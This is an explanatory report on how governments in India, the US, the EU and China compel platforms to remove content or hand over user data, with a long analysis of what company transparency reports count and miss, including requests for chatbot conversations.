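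X, formerly Twitter, challenged Sahyog in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that officials may block content only under section 69A, with that section's safeguards. The government defended Sahyog as a tool for cooperation, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. The government is right in a narrow sense, since a platform can ignore a section 79 notice and defend the post in court without immunity. Rhode Island's commission made a similar argument about its notices in *Bantam Books*, but the US Supreme Court rejected it.

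In September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's case and upheld the Sahyog portal, calling it "an instrument of public good" (quoted in The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*). He also held that X, as an American company, could not claim the free-speech rights that India's constitution reserves for citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning weak, partly because the constitution's guarantee of equality covers foreign companies.

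X appealed, but no court has ruled on the appeal. On July 22, 2026, India's Supreme Court paused it and three related cases while considering the government's request that the Supreme Court take them over, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The pause benefits the government because officials can keep using the portal in the meantime. The Gujarat High Court has directed X to join the portal, and X asked that court in August to modify the direction, according to Live Law's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

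A user did win a smaller case. A police superintendent in Haryana had Facebook block the page of a local news company, Haryana 24 News, without notice to the company. One of its directors was accused of extortion, and the police said the director was using the page to intimidate the victim. The Punjab and Haryana High Court set the order aside on October 5, 2026. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports two grounds: a police officer who sends such a notice must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general, and the authorities must give the user a copy when they send it to the platform. The written rules do not mention a copy, but the judge thought natural justice required one.

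Police do not always respect the limit on rank. In *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026), the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta says that inspectors, who rank well below a superintendent, sent notices to X about two of his videos. One video showed pilgrims blocking a highway, and the police said it promoted violence. Gupta says senior officers in both districts knew nothing about the notices when he called them.

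In December the technology ministry advised platforms to share takedown notices with the affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advice does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. It may not be binding, because in late August the ministry was still preparing a rule that would require platforms to follow its advisories.

### How American investigators demand user data

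American law asks for more justification as the data becomes more revealing. The main tools are these:

| Demand | Who issues it | Must a judge approve? | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, a grand jury or an agency | No | Name, address, payment details, connection records |
| Court order | A judge, at a prosecutor's request | Yes, on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | Also records such as whom the user emailed and when |
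| Search warrant | A judge, at an investigator's request | Yes, on probable cause | Also the content of messages and files |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | No | Name, address, length of service and billing records |
| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence | A judge approves the general procedures but not each target | Messages and files of foreigners abroad |

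Suppose the FBI is investigating threats sent from an email account. Agents could subpoena the provider to learn whose credit card pays for the account and get a court order to learn who else the owner writes to, but they would need a warrant to read the messages. The provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow any of these demands. In most cases the government does not have to tell the user about them. The provider may tell the user, and large providers often promise to, unless a judge has issued a gag order because a warning could endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or otherwise seriously harm the investigation.

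Judges used to issue many gag orders with no end date. Microsoft sued over them in 2016 and dropped the case in 2017, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to request gags of no more than a year in most cases. With national security letters, the FBI imposes the gag itself by certifying that disclosure could cause harm. The user has to rely on the company to object, and if it does, the government has to go to court within 30 days to defend the secrecy.

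A company can hand over only the data it has. When a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal provided the date a user's account was created and the date it last connected, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Signal encrypts messages so that it can't read them. With a warrant, investigators could have obtained far more from a provider that holds the encryption keys to a user's photos and backups.

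### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. It lapsed on June 12, 2026, but agencies are still collecting data under it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, approves the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies then choose the targets, and there were about 350,000 in 2025.

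Orders already in effect when the law lapsed continue until they expire. Lawmakers say the court approved the latest set in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but nobody has published it. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Glenn Gerstell, the National Security Agency's former top lawyer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought Congress was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk.

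Companies therefore still have to comply. A provider can challenge a directive before the court, but if it simply refuses, the court can order it to obey and hold it in contempt. The provider would also risk heavy fines, according to the Brennan Center. Targets do not learn of the surveillance unless the government later uses the results against them, for example at a trial.

When Americans write to foreigners, the agencies can collect their messages too, because they collect both sides of a conversation. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. A 2024 law also let the government compel more kinds of company to help, which Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center described to Congress as a "dizzying range". Privacy groups want to require a warrant for searches about Americans, but that would not protect a foreigner in Delhi or Berlin whose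 email is with an American company.

In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress begins in January. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) notes that the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to reform it. The matter was unsettled in mid-November. If nothing passes before the current orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets probably would not meet that standard.

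### Subpoenas for the names of critics

In 2017, US Customs and Border Protection ordered Twitter to identify the person behind @ALT_USCIS, an anonymous account that criticized the administration's immigration policy. It used an administrative subpoena, which an agency official can sign without a judge or grand jury. The statute it relied on was meant for inspecting import records. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew the demand the next day.

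In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security used the same customs statute to subpoena Meta for the identity of whoever ran MontCo Community Watch, a Facebook and Instagram account that reported on immigration agents in a Pennsylvania county. Meta told the account's owner, who challenged the subpoena in court with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. The department withdrew it in January 2026, before a judge ruled. The New York Times reported the following month that the department had sent technology companies hundreds of such subpoenas, and that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of them.

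A company can refuse an administrative subpoena without immediate penalty, because the agency has to ask a judge to enforce it. But the agency risks little by sending one. If the company complies, the agency gets the name it wanted. If someone challenges the subpoena, the agency can withdraw it before a court decides whether it was lawful, then send the same kind of demand about someone else. The owner of MontCo Community Watch could object only because Meta had told them about the subpoena.

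### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. But agencies can often buy similar records from a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. For example, a weather app may record a phone's location and share it with an advertising company. A broker buys the data, combines it with data from other apps, and sells access to anyone who pays, including the government. The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but the address where a phone spends every night makes its owner fairly easy to identify.

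Agencies argue that *Carpenter* concerned a demand for records, not a purchase, and that they may buy data that any company can buy. Federal privacy law leaves room for this because it bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving the government most customer records but generally does not apply to data brokers. Critics reply that a person's movements are just as revealing whether the police demand the records or buy them. The Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* seems to favor the critics, though the decision did not address purchases.

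Only the agency itself approves these purchases. The broker has no reason to object because it wants the sale, and the people whose data is sold never hear of it, so hardly anyone is in a position to sue. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had bought phone location data without first completing legally required privacy assessments.

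### Chatbot conversations

OpenAI's policy is to give investigators basic account details in response to a subpoena but to require a warrant for users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. This treats a chatbot much like an email service. Courts will probably do the same, but a prosecutor could argue that people who type a question to a company have chosen to share it and so can't expect privacy. The Supreme Court weakened that argument for phone location records in *Carpenter* but did not reject it entirely.

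In October 2025, Forbes reported the first publicly known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's prompts. The suspected administrator of a child abuse site had told an undercover Homeland Security agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agent did not know his identity, so the warrant ordered OpenAI to find the account that had entered those prompts and hand over its other conversations, along with names, addresses and payment details. OpenAI supplied data, but by then investigators had identified a suspect from what he said in the undercover chats.

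A judge approved that warrant, which concerned one suspect in a serious crime. The same method could identify someone who asked a chatbot for help with a leaflet against the government, if investigators could persuade a judge that the leaflet was evidence of a crime. If the person were a foreigner abroad, an intelligence agency might not need a judge to approve the individual target. It could send the chatbot company a secret Section 702 directive, if the company counts as a communications provider under the widened definition.

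Chatbot users also have less technical protection than Signal users, because the model has to process the text of a question to answer it. Deleting a conversation may not erase it. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright suit. The order applied for about four months. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN, a free browser extension with millions of users, had been copying their chats with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and sharing them with an affiliated data broker. There is no public evidence that a government agency has bought such chats, but on the government's own theory it would not need a warrant to do so.

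### The sale of TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed a law giving ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that, app stores that carried TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. No judge had to approve the demand, though the company could challenge it in court. TikTok and a group of its users did, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The justices relied on the risk that China would collect data about 170 million Americans. They did not decide whether Congress could have forced a sale just to stop China from manipulating what those people see.

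President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing the law while he looked for a buyer, and the sale closed on January 22, 2026. A new joint venture now runs the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, own 15 percent each, and other investors hold most of the rest. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit.

The joint venture controls American users' data, which it stores in Oracle's cloud, and decides what content to remove. It also controls the recommendation system in the United States and is responsible for retraining it on American data. But ByteDance developed the underlying algorithm, licenses it to the venture, and still runs the advertising and shopping businesses. The law required a sale to end "any cooperation" over the recommendation algorithm, and the license seems to be a form of cooperation.

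Under the law, the president decides whether a sale meets its requirements, and Trump had declared in September 2025 that this one did. This gave him a large say in who would own one of the country's main sources of news. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a political ally of Trump. No public evidence shows that the president has told the new owners what to recommend, but the First Amendment would not stop them from choosing on their own to favor him.

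## What do transparency reports count, and what do they miss?

People affected by government demands often never hear about them, so the best public evidence comes from transparency reports, in which companies periodically publish how many demands they received to remove content or hand over user data, and how they responded. These counts are a fairly reliable measure of how often governments use formal legal demands. They are much less useful for estimating how much data governments get, and they leave out data that governments buy from brokers.

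### From Google's first count to the Snowden leaks

Google began publishing transparency reports in April 2010, a few months after it accused hackers in China of breaking into its systems. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, its figures show how often it handed over any data only from the second half of 2010, and how many accounts were involved only from 2011. In an early statement, included in ITPro's *Google grants 72 per cent of UK Government data requests*, Google explained that one request might concern a single user or many, and might be valid for only some of the data requested.

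Twitter followed in 2012 and Microsoft in early 2013. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about the agency's collection of data from internet companies. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple all published their first reports by November. They had a commercial reason to do so, since low numbers could reassure the many customers who now suspected them of giving the agency whatever it wanted.

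But the government would not let companies publish the numbers people most wanted to see. Yahoo included national security demands in its total but could not list them separately, according to The Verge's *Yahoo publishes first transparency report, but can’t provide NSA specifics*. Google could report national security letters, which are FBI demands for basic account details, only in ranges of 1,000. The Verge's *Google transparency report censorship* (2013) describes how Google, Microsoft, Apple and others petitioned the government to relax the secrecy.

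### How to read a count of data requests

A typical report gives the number of requests, the number of accounts they name, and the share of requests that yielded some data. Suppose a company reports 1,000 requests that name 1,800 accounts, and 80 percent of the requests yielded data. The company therefore disclosed something in 800 cases and nothing in the other 200. If it disclosed only one account in each of the 800 cases, the total is 800. At the other extreme, the 200 failed requests named one account each, and the company disclosed all the rest:

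1,800 − 200 = 1,600.

If no two requests name the same account, the true number is somewhere between 800 and 1,600, and nobody can work out the exact figure from the report. But Google counts an account twice if investigators send a subpoena and later a warrant, and it also counts accounts that turn out not to exist.

The range is just as wide with real figures. Google's *Global requests for user information* lists 236,520 requests naming 510,794 accounts in the first half of 2024, and Google disclosed some data for 82 percent of the requests. By the same arithmetic, it disclosed data from about 194,000 to 468,000 of the accounts it counted.

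The other large companies publish similar figures. The figures below come from Google, Apple, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. Meta's percentage comes from Voronoi, a data chart site, which took it from Meta's report.

| Company | Period | Requests | Yielded some data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–June 2024 | 236,520 | 82% |
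| Meta | January–June 2025 | 374,516 | 78.7% |
| Apple (accounts) | July–December 2025 | 32,240 | 84% |
| Microsoft (consumer services) | July–December 2025 | 27,412 | 66% |

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake because they cover different periods, and Apple counts another 29,948 requests about devices separately. Meta complied at least in part with 78.7 percent of requests, which Voronoi misreported as supplying 78.7 percent of "the requested data". Under Meta's definition, a request for ten years of email would count as complied with even if the company handed over only the owner's name. Microsoft's figures are more helpful because they separate content from other records. It disclosed the content of messages or files in about 5 percent of cases and only other records in 61 percent. It rejected 21 percent of the requests and found no data for the other 13 percent.

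A response rate doesn't indicate what kind of data a company provided. Apple, for example, provided data in response to 88 percent of account requests from both Britain and China. It handed over content, such as photos or backups, in 293 of 441 cases in China, but in only 2 of 3,296 in Britain. This comparison is also misleading, because British authorities can get content through warrants under an agreement with the United States, which Apple lists separately. Apple may report the number of these warrants only as a range, which was 2,000 to 2,499 for the same six months.

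Comparisons over time within one company are safer. Google has used the same basic measure of yield since late 2010, and its half-yearly total has grown almost seventeenfold since then. Proton, which sells encrypted email, added up the American requests to Google, Apple and Meta and found a 770 percent rise in a decade, according to The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026). It put the number of accounts disclosed at more than 3.5 million, or 6.7 million with foreign intelligence demands. The rise is credible, but Proton's account figure must be partly an estimate, because Google and Apple report how many accounts ordinary requests name, not how many accounts the companies disclose. The totals also don't count distinct people, since someone under surveillance for two years can appear in four successive half-yearly counts.

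### Removals by country and legal ground

For removals, companies count both the requests they receive and the items named in those requests, such as videos or web addresses. Google received 60,159 removal requests in the first half of 2023 and 40,239 a year later, a fall of a third. But the number of items rose by about 10 percent, to 604,741, according to Google's *Government requests to remove content*. A government and its critics could therefore cite different counts to argue over whether the government is restrained.

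Google's staff choose the legal ground recorded for each request, so Google can describe a demand more bluntly than the government would. For example, Google classed 181 of Bangladesh's 279 requests in the first half of 2025 as attempts to remove "government criticism", according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025*. The most common ground in early 2024 was national security, with 11,886 requests, followed by copyright, with 8,740.

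India sent Google 4,006 requests to remove 65,091 items in the first half of 2026, up 61 percent in six months. Only Russia and South Korea sent more. IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026) reports that police made 72 percent of the Indian requests and courts 17 percent. This fits a system in which officials can demand removals without a judge's approval. Google removed about a third of the items, took no action on 19,402, and said it had too little information to act on another 17,473.

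"Removal rate" also has more than one meaning. Kieran Maynard, who helped write Google's reports on Greater China for ten years, uses a rate in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* that includes items that had already disappeared before Google acted. That rate is a reasonable measure of what is no longer online, but it overstates what Google took down because a government asked.

Meta uses a narrower definition, counting only content that it restricts because of local law and that does not break its own rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the previous edition show that the total fell from 84.6 million items in late 2024 to 35 million in early 2025 and 27 million in late 2025. Meta attributes both falls to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. The global total is therefore a poor measure of censorship around the world, since its changes mostly reflect the settings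 of a filter in one country.

### Requests for chatbot conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic report on much smaller numbers of requests. OpenAI's are growing quickly, according to its reports and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*:

| Period | Account details | Conversations and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

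The categories are the same throughout, so the elevenfold rise in a year and a half is real. It probably comes partly from growth in ChatGPT users and partly from investigators learning that chat histories can be evidence.

OpenAI also publishes the number of accounts whose data it disclosed, which removes the uncertainty in the worked example. In late 2025 it handed over conversations or files from 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 content requests. The other large companies could presumably do the same. But a count still doesn't show how broad each demand was. A warrant to find whoever typed certain prompts adds one to the total, as does a warrant for a known suspect's chats.

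Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it complied with both of the content requests it received, which named 8 accounts, and provided data in response to 7 of 20 requests for account details. Its account figures include everyone named in a request, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

### Secret demands and *Twitter v. Garland*

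In 2014, after Microsoft and other companies sued, the government allowed them for the first time to publish figures on orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress wrote a version of that arrangement into the USA FREEDOM Act the following year. Companies can now choose among several formats, all of which use ranges. Apple and Microsoft separate demands for content from other demands and report in bands of 500. OpenAI combines all its national security demands and reports in bands of 250. Anthropic uses bands of 100 but reports only once a year, after a year's delay.

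For the second half of 2025, Apple reported between 500 and 999 FISA demands for content, covering between 77,500 and 77,999 accounts. That is an average of at least 77 accounts per demand, compared with about three for an ordinary account request. Apple's report gives the least detail about these FISA demands and the most about ordinary American requests, yet the FISA demands covered more accounts than the 52,948 named in all the ordinary American requests in those six months.

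Reporting in bands of 500 loses little precision when the count is around 77,500, but a band can leave a small count almost unknown. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 national security demands for late 2025, so it may have received none, or more than three times as many as its 75 ordinary content requests.

Twitter wanted to publish the exact number of demands it had received in the second half of 2013. In 2014 it gave the FBI a draft report, and the FBI said the figures were classified. Twitter sued that October, in the case later known as *Twitter v. Garland*. The government argued that foreign spies and terrorists could use exact figures to work out which services it was watching. If Twitter reported zero, they would know it was safe to talk there, and if the number later jumped, they would know to leave. Twitter replied that it had a First Amendment right to tell the public about surveillance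 of its users, and that totals would not identify anyone.

A federal judge ruled for the government in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in March 2023. The appeals court accepted that the government was restricting speech because of its content and applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. It still found the restriction narrow enough, relying partly on classified statements that Twitter's lawyers could not read. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, when the numbers were ten years old.

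The government's argument is reasonable for recent figures from a small service. It is much weaker for decade-old figures, or for a company as large as Apple, because any competent spy already assumes that American agencies can get data from iCloud. Now that Twitter has lost, more exact reporting is most likely to come through Congress.

### Influence that leaves no entry

When an agency buys phone locations from a broker, it makes no demand to Apple or Google, so the purchase does not appear in either company's transparency report. Google says it does not sell personal information to anyone, including governments, but brokers can still get location data from apps on Android phones.

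When investigators ask Microsoft for a business customer's data, Microsoft tries to redirect them to the customer. If it succeeds, Microsoft discloses nothing, but the agency may still get the same data from the customer, which probably publishes no transparency report. Microsoft received 190 requests for business data in late 2025. In 96 cases, Microsoft rejected the request, had no data, or redirected the investigators, or the investigators withdrew the request.

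Transparency reports tend to miss informal pressure to remove speech because companies attribute the removals to their own rules. When Facebook took down the Chicago group about immigration agents, Meta said the group had broken its policy on coordinated harm. Meta's count of restrictions under local law does not cover removals on that ground, however hard an official pushed for them. Google's definition is broader because it includes government requests to check content against Google's own policies, but an official's phone call is counted only if someone at the company logs it as a request.

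Figures from the blogging site Tumblr suggest that this distinction matters. In the first half of 2025, its owner, Automattic, responded to 85 percent of government takedown demands by removing content under Tumblr's own rules, and to only 4 percent by removing content solely because a government had asked. If Automattic published only the 4 percent figure, governments would seem to have almost no influence on Tumblr. The 85 percent figure may exaggerate their influence, since Tumblr might have found and removed some of the posts anyway.

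A change to a ranking system is harder still to count. If officials persuade a platform to show fewer posts about a protest, every post stays online, so there is no removal to list. There is also nothing to list when an official persuades an AI provider to retrain its model or add a line to its system prompt, because the official has not asked for anyone's data or for the removal of any post. Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude, so outsiders can see when the wording changes, but not who suggested the change. They have no comparable way to check a model's training.

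Governments have also begun to make demands about who can use a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its advanced models. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to cooperate on protocols for future models, as DW reported. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). These two interventions affected far more people than all the data requests OpenAI and Anthropic received that year, and neither fits any category in the companies' reports on government requests.

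### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Since September 2023, the largest platforms in the European Union have had to send the European Commission a record of almost every moderation decision, and the Commission publishes the records in a searchable database. Smaller platforms joined later, though the smallest are exempt. Each record gives the action the platform took, its legal or contractual grounds, the date, and whether software made the decision. The database covers demotions and account suspensions as well as removals. A researcher could look for a rise in demotions in the week after a minister complained about a subject, which would be impossible with half-yearly totals.

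The early records were not good enough for much of this work. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared all 353 million records that the eight largest social networks filed in the first 100 days with the companies' own transparency reports. A substantial fraction of the records were inconsistent, and X's were the worst. X recorded no automated decisions, although its transparency report described automated enforcement. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues, who studied a sample of 131 million records, found that platforms overwhelmingly cited their own terms of service, and seldom the law, to justify their decisions. The Commission has since introduced common reporting templates, so newer records may be better.

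For anyone studying governments, the main problem is that the database omits the cases in which a government's role is clearest, and better records would not fix this. A platform doesn't have to file a record when it obeys a formal removal order from an authority. If an official sends an informal tip and the platform applies its own rules, the platform files a record but doesn't have to name the official in it. The database also leaves out the posts, so a researcher can't judge whether a decision was right.

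EU law requires platforms to count formal orders in separate reports, but these are also incomplete. In an August 2025 report, Meta listed 1,937 orders for data about Facebook users under the relevant article of the Digital Services Act. Meta warned that these were a small subset of the requests it received, and that authorities typically chose which ones to submit under that article. It recommended its voluntary global report as the more comprehensive record. Google also cautions in its *EU DSA Report* that its voluntary and mandatory figures are not necessarily comparable.

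### Restraint or reassurance?

Supporters of transparency reports hope that publicity will make agencies ask for less data and companies refuse more requests. Google's early record seems to support this. Google provided data in response to 93 percent of American requests in 2010 and 83 percent in the first half of 2013, according to MPR News' *Governments mining Google for more personal data* (2013). Worldwide, the share fell from 76 percent in late 2010 to 60 percent in late 2016.

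Then it climbed to 82 percent by early 2024, while the number of requests grew fivefold. Google may have become more compliant, or agencies may have learned to write requests that it could not reject. Google now runs an online system where verified agencies submit requests and download the results, which probably reduces mistakes. The figures fit either explanation because they include no independent judgment of whether each request was justified. But they make it hard to believe that publicity has restrained governments much. Christopher Parsons similarly concluded in a 2019 study of telecommunications companies' reports that companies sometimes improved what they published, but that this did not necessarily lead governments to reveal more about their own activities.

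Transparency reports can omit a whole category of demands when a government forbids companies to disclose it. The clearest example is government demands for records of the notifications that apps send to people's phones, which Senator Ron Wyden revealed in December 2023. Apple said that the US government had barred it from disclosing these demands, so years of its reports had left them out. Once the practice was public, Apple began to require a judge's approval for such demands and added them to its reports. It received 489 in the second half of 2025.

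Critics worry that the reports make government access look normal. A table in which Apple satisfies 84 percent of requests can look like a record of good customer service, and readers can't tell a subpoena for a fraudster's name from one for the name of a government critic. The worry is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that the reports make people more accepting of surveillance. Critics also use facts from the reports. For example, Meta disclosed that 77.3 percent of American requests in early 2025 came with a gag order, which readers might otherwise have assumed was the exception.

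A more practical weakness is that companies control most of the reporting. In March 2026 Meta postponed its data-request figures for late 2025 until its next report because it had changed its schedule. *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* (Van der Sar, 2026) found that Google's public page on copyright removals had not changed since May 2026, although the underlying data showed another 3.4 billion reported web addresses. Copyright holders, not governments, send most of those notices, but Google could also stop updating its figures on government demands.

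Companies may worry more about investigations than about the statistics in their own transparency reports. In October 2026, Google, Meta and others were resisting the Trump administration's demands to identify people who had criticized immigration authorities, according to *טראמפ לא יאהב את זה*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Maariv. The newspaper linked their resistance to the prospect of Democratic gains in the midterm elections and of investigations in Congress. A congressional committee could demand the subpoenas themselves and the companies' replies, and so learn whom the government had been trying to identify.

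## How does China make platforms enforce state control of speech?

Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post, and officials can fine a company, suspend its service or close it. Companies therefore employ their own censors and write their own lists of forbidden words, so the government seldom needs to pick out individual posts. Unlike Google and Meta, Chinese platforms generally don't publish counts of government demands, so outsiders have had to learn how the system works from leaked instructions, experiments, former censors and, in one case, three months of fieldwork in a county office.

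### What officials require of companies

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which took its present form in 2014. It is both a government agency and a Communist Party office, with branches down to the county level. A company needs a licence from the industry ministry to run a commercial internet service and a separate permit from the CAC to carry news. Officials can withdraw either.

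Chinese platforms have no protection against regulators comparable to the immunity of an Indian platform, which can lose it by ignoring a notice about an unlawful post. Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship* that the Chinese government can hold a company liable for illegal content even if nobody there knew the content was illegal. The legal categories of banned content are vague enough to cover almost anything. In mid-2023, for example, official cremation statistics that contradicted the government's Covid death toll began to disappear from social media.

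Under the latest version of the Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to remove or report prohibited content faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) in severe cases, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A large platform can easily afford that. The CAC said it penalized Weibo, a service similar to X, 44 times in the first eleven months of 2021, with fines totaling only 14.3 million yuan. But the law also lets officials shut down an app or website. In April 2018 they permanently closed Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app whose fans had begun to meet offline and greet each other with coded car honks. The founder of its owner, ByteDance, apologized and promised to increase the company's content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

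Users have to register with a phone number, and they need identification to get one. They can post under a nickname, but the company can still tell the police who they are. A platform that keeps serving unverified users can lose its licence.

Some government instructions are very specific. In August 2023, officials told platforms to delete the songs, hashtags and merchandise of the band Slap but to leave up posts that criticized it. Other instructions are general. In China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, a former Weibo employee describes a colleague who attended government meetings and returned with "very vague orders".

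Officials have not issued a master list of banned words. China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) reports that there was none even in 2011, when the authorities were suppressing calls for a "Jasmine Revolution", and companies' lists still differ. Batke and Edelson think the lack of a master list suits the government. If officials supplied a complete list, a company could excuse any lapse by saying the word was not on it. A company that has to guess will often delete anything officials might object to.

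Platforms need a lot of staff to guess what the state wants censored. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) counted more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship-related jobs between 2015 and 2022, and found no evidence that better software had much effect on hiring. More than 3,000 firms exist just to supply such workers to other companies.

Officials also check the companies' work. In 2020 the CAC hired a state research institute to build a system that would post banned material on commercial platforms to test their response. The CAC also runs periodic clean-up campaigns. By September 2026, one against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and led to action against 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, impersonation and content harmful to minors, so the total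 doesn't show how much political speech it removed. Some enforcement is petty, as when police punished two people for trolling a village official about "gold" earrings, according to Zheng's *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (2026).

### One post from upload to deletion

Suppose a woman in an eastern county posts a video on Weibo of parents outside a battery factory that they say poisoned their children. She writes that the parents will be back on Saturday.

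When a user posts on Weibo, the company already has her phone number. Its software compares her text and images with the company's lists of sensitive material. Some words block a post by themselves, others only in combination. A reviewer at a search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that "concentration camp" became sensitive only next to "Xinjiang", the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Weibo's software can reject the user's post, publish it, or hold it for a person to read. It can also show the post only to her, so that she believes it is public. Weibo had begun doing this by 2012.

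If the software holds the post, a reviewer decides what to do with it. According to the same interview, frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than four seconds for each in a ten-hour shift.

Suppose the post gets through and thousands of people share it by evening. Weibo and the county's cyberspace office notice the surge, and the office's staff start reporting the post through the app. If higher officials fear that the protest could grow, they order platforms to remove everything about it. Weibo adds the factory's name to its list and deletes the copies, including any that hide the text in an image or swap words for ones that sound alike. Sina, Weibo's parent company, gave staff five minutes to delete harmful posts, according to a leaked notice described in CPJ's *Challenged in China*.

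Weibo may then suspend her account. If she has many followers, it may also report her to the authorities. In a 2021 study summarized by Batke and Edelson, Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller found that companies chose whom to report mainly by how influential the person was and how fast the post was spreading, and less by the post's subject.

### The data companies must keep and share

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to verify users' identities, keep network logs for at least six months, and give technical help to the police and security services. Operators of critical systems, such as telecommunications networks, must store personal information and important data inside China and need official clearance to send it abroad. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, ranks data by its importance to the state. It requires companies to cooperate when police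 or state security officers want data for an investigation, and bars them from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without permission. A law on intelligence work also gives companies a general duty to assist with that work.

The Data Security Law requires officers to go through a strict approval process before they demand data, but the approval comes from within the state, not from an independent judge. Twitter sued US Customs in 2017 to protect an anonymous critic, and the agency withdrew its demand, but a Chinese platform can't realistically do the same.

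Data localisation also affects foreign companies. Since 2018 Apple has kept Chinese customers' iCloud data with a partner owned by the Guizhou provincial government. This probably helps explain why Apple reports so many more disclosures of content to China than to Britain.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised fines and added a commitment to support AI development, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) explains that the amendments also let Chinese authorities act against any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. Previously, they could act against foreign conduct only if it endangered critical infrastructure.

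### Golden shares and the algorithm registry

A golden share is a small state holding, usually 1 percent, with rights far beyond its size. In January 2023 an entity under the CAC's investment fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The subsidiary appointed a new director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The rights attached to many golden share deals were unclear. The law professor Angela Zhang says in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that at Sina and ByteDance the state gained a board seat, a veto over important decisions and a more direct say over content.

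The same fund had put money into more than 40 technology firms by 2022, but most of those holdings did not appear to be golden shares, according to Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*. A 1 percent golden share can be useful even to a regulator that has the power to close the company, because a director can learn about a product before its launch and object in private, which is much less disruptive than shutting the product down afterwards.

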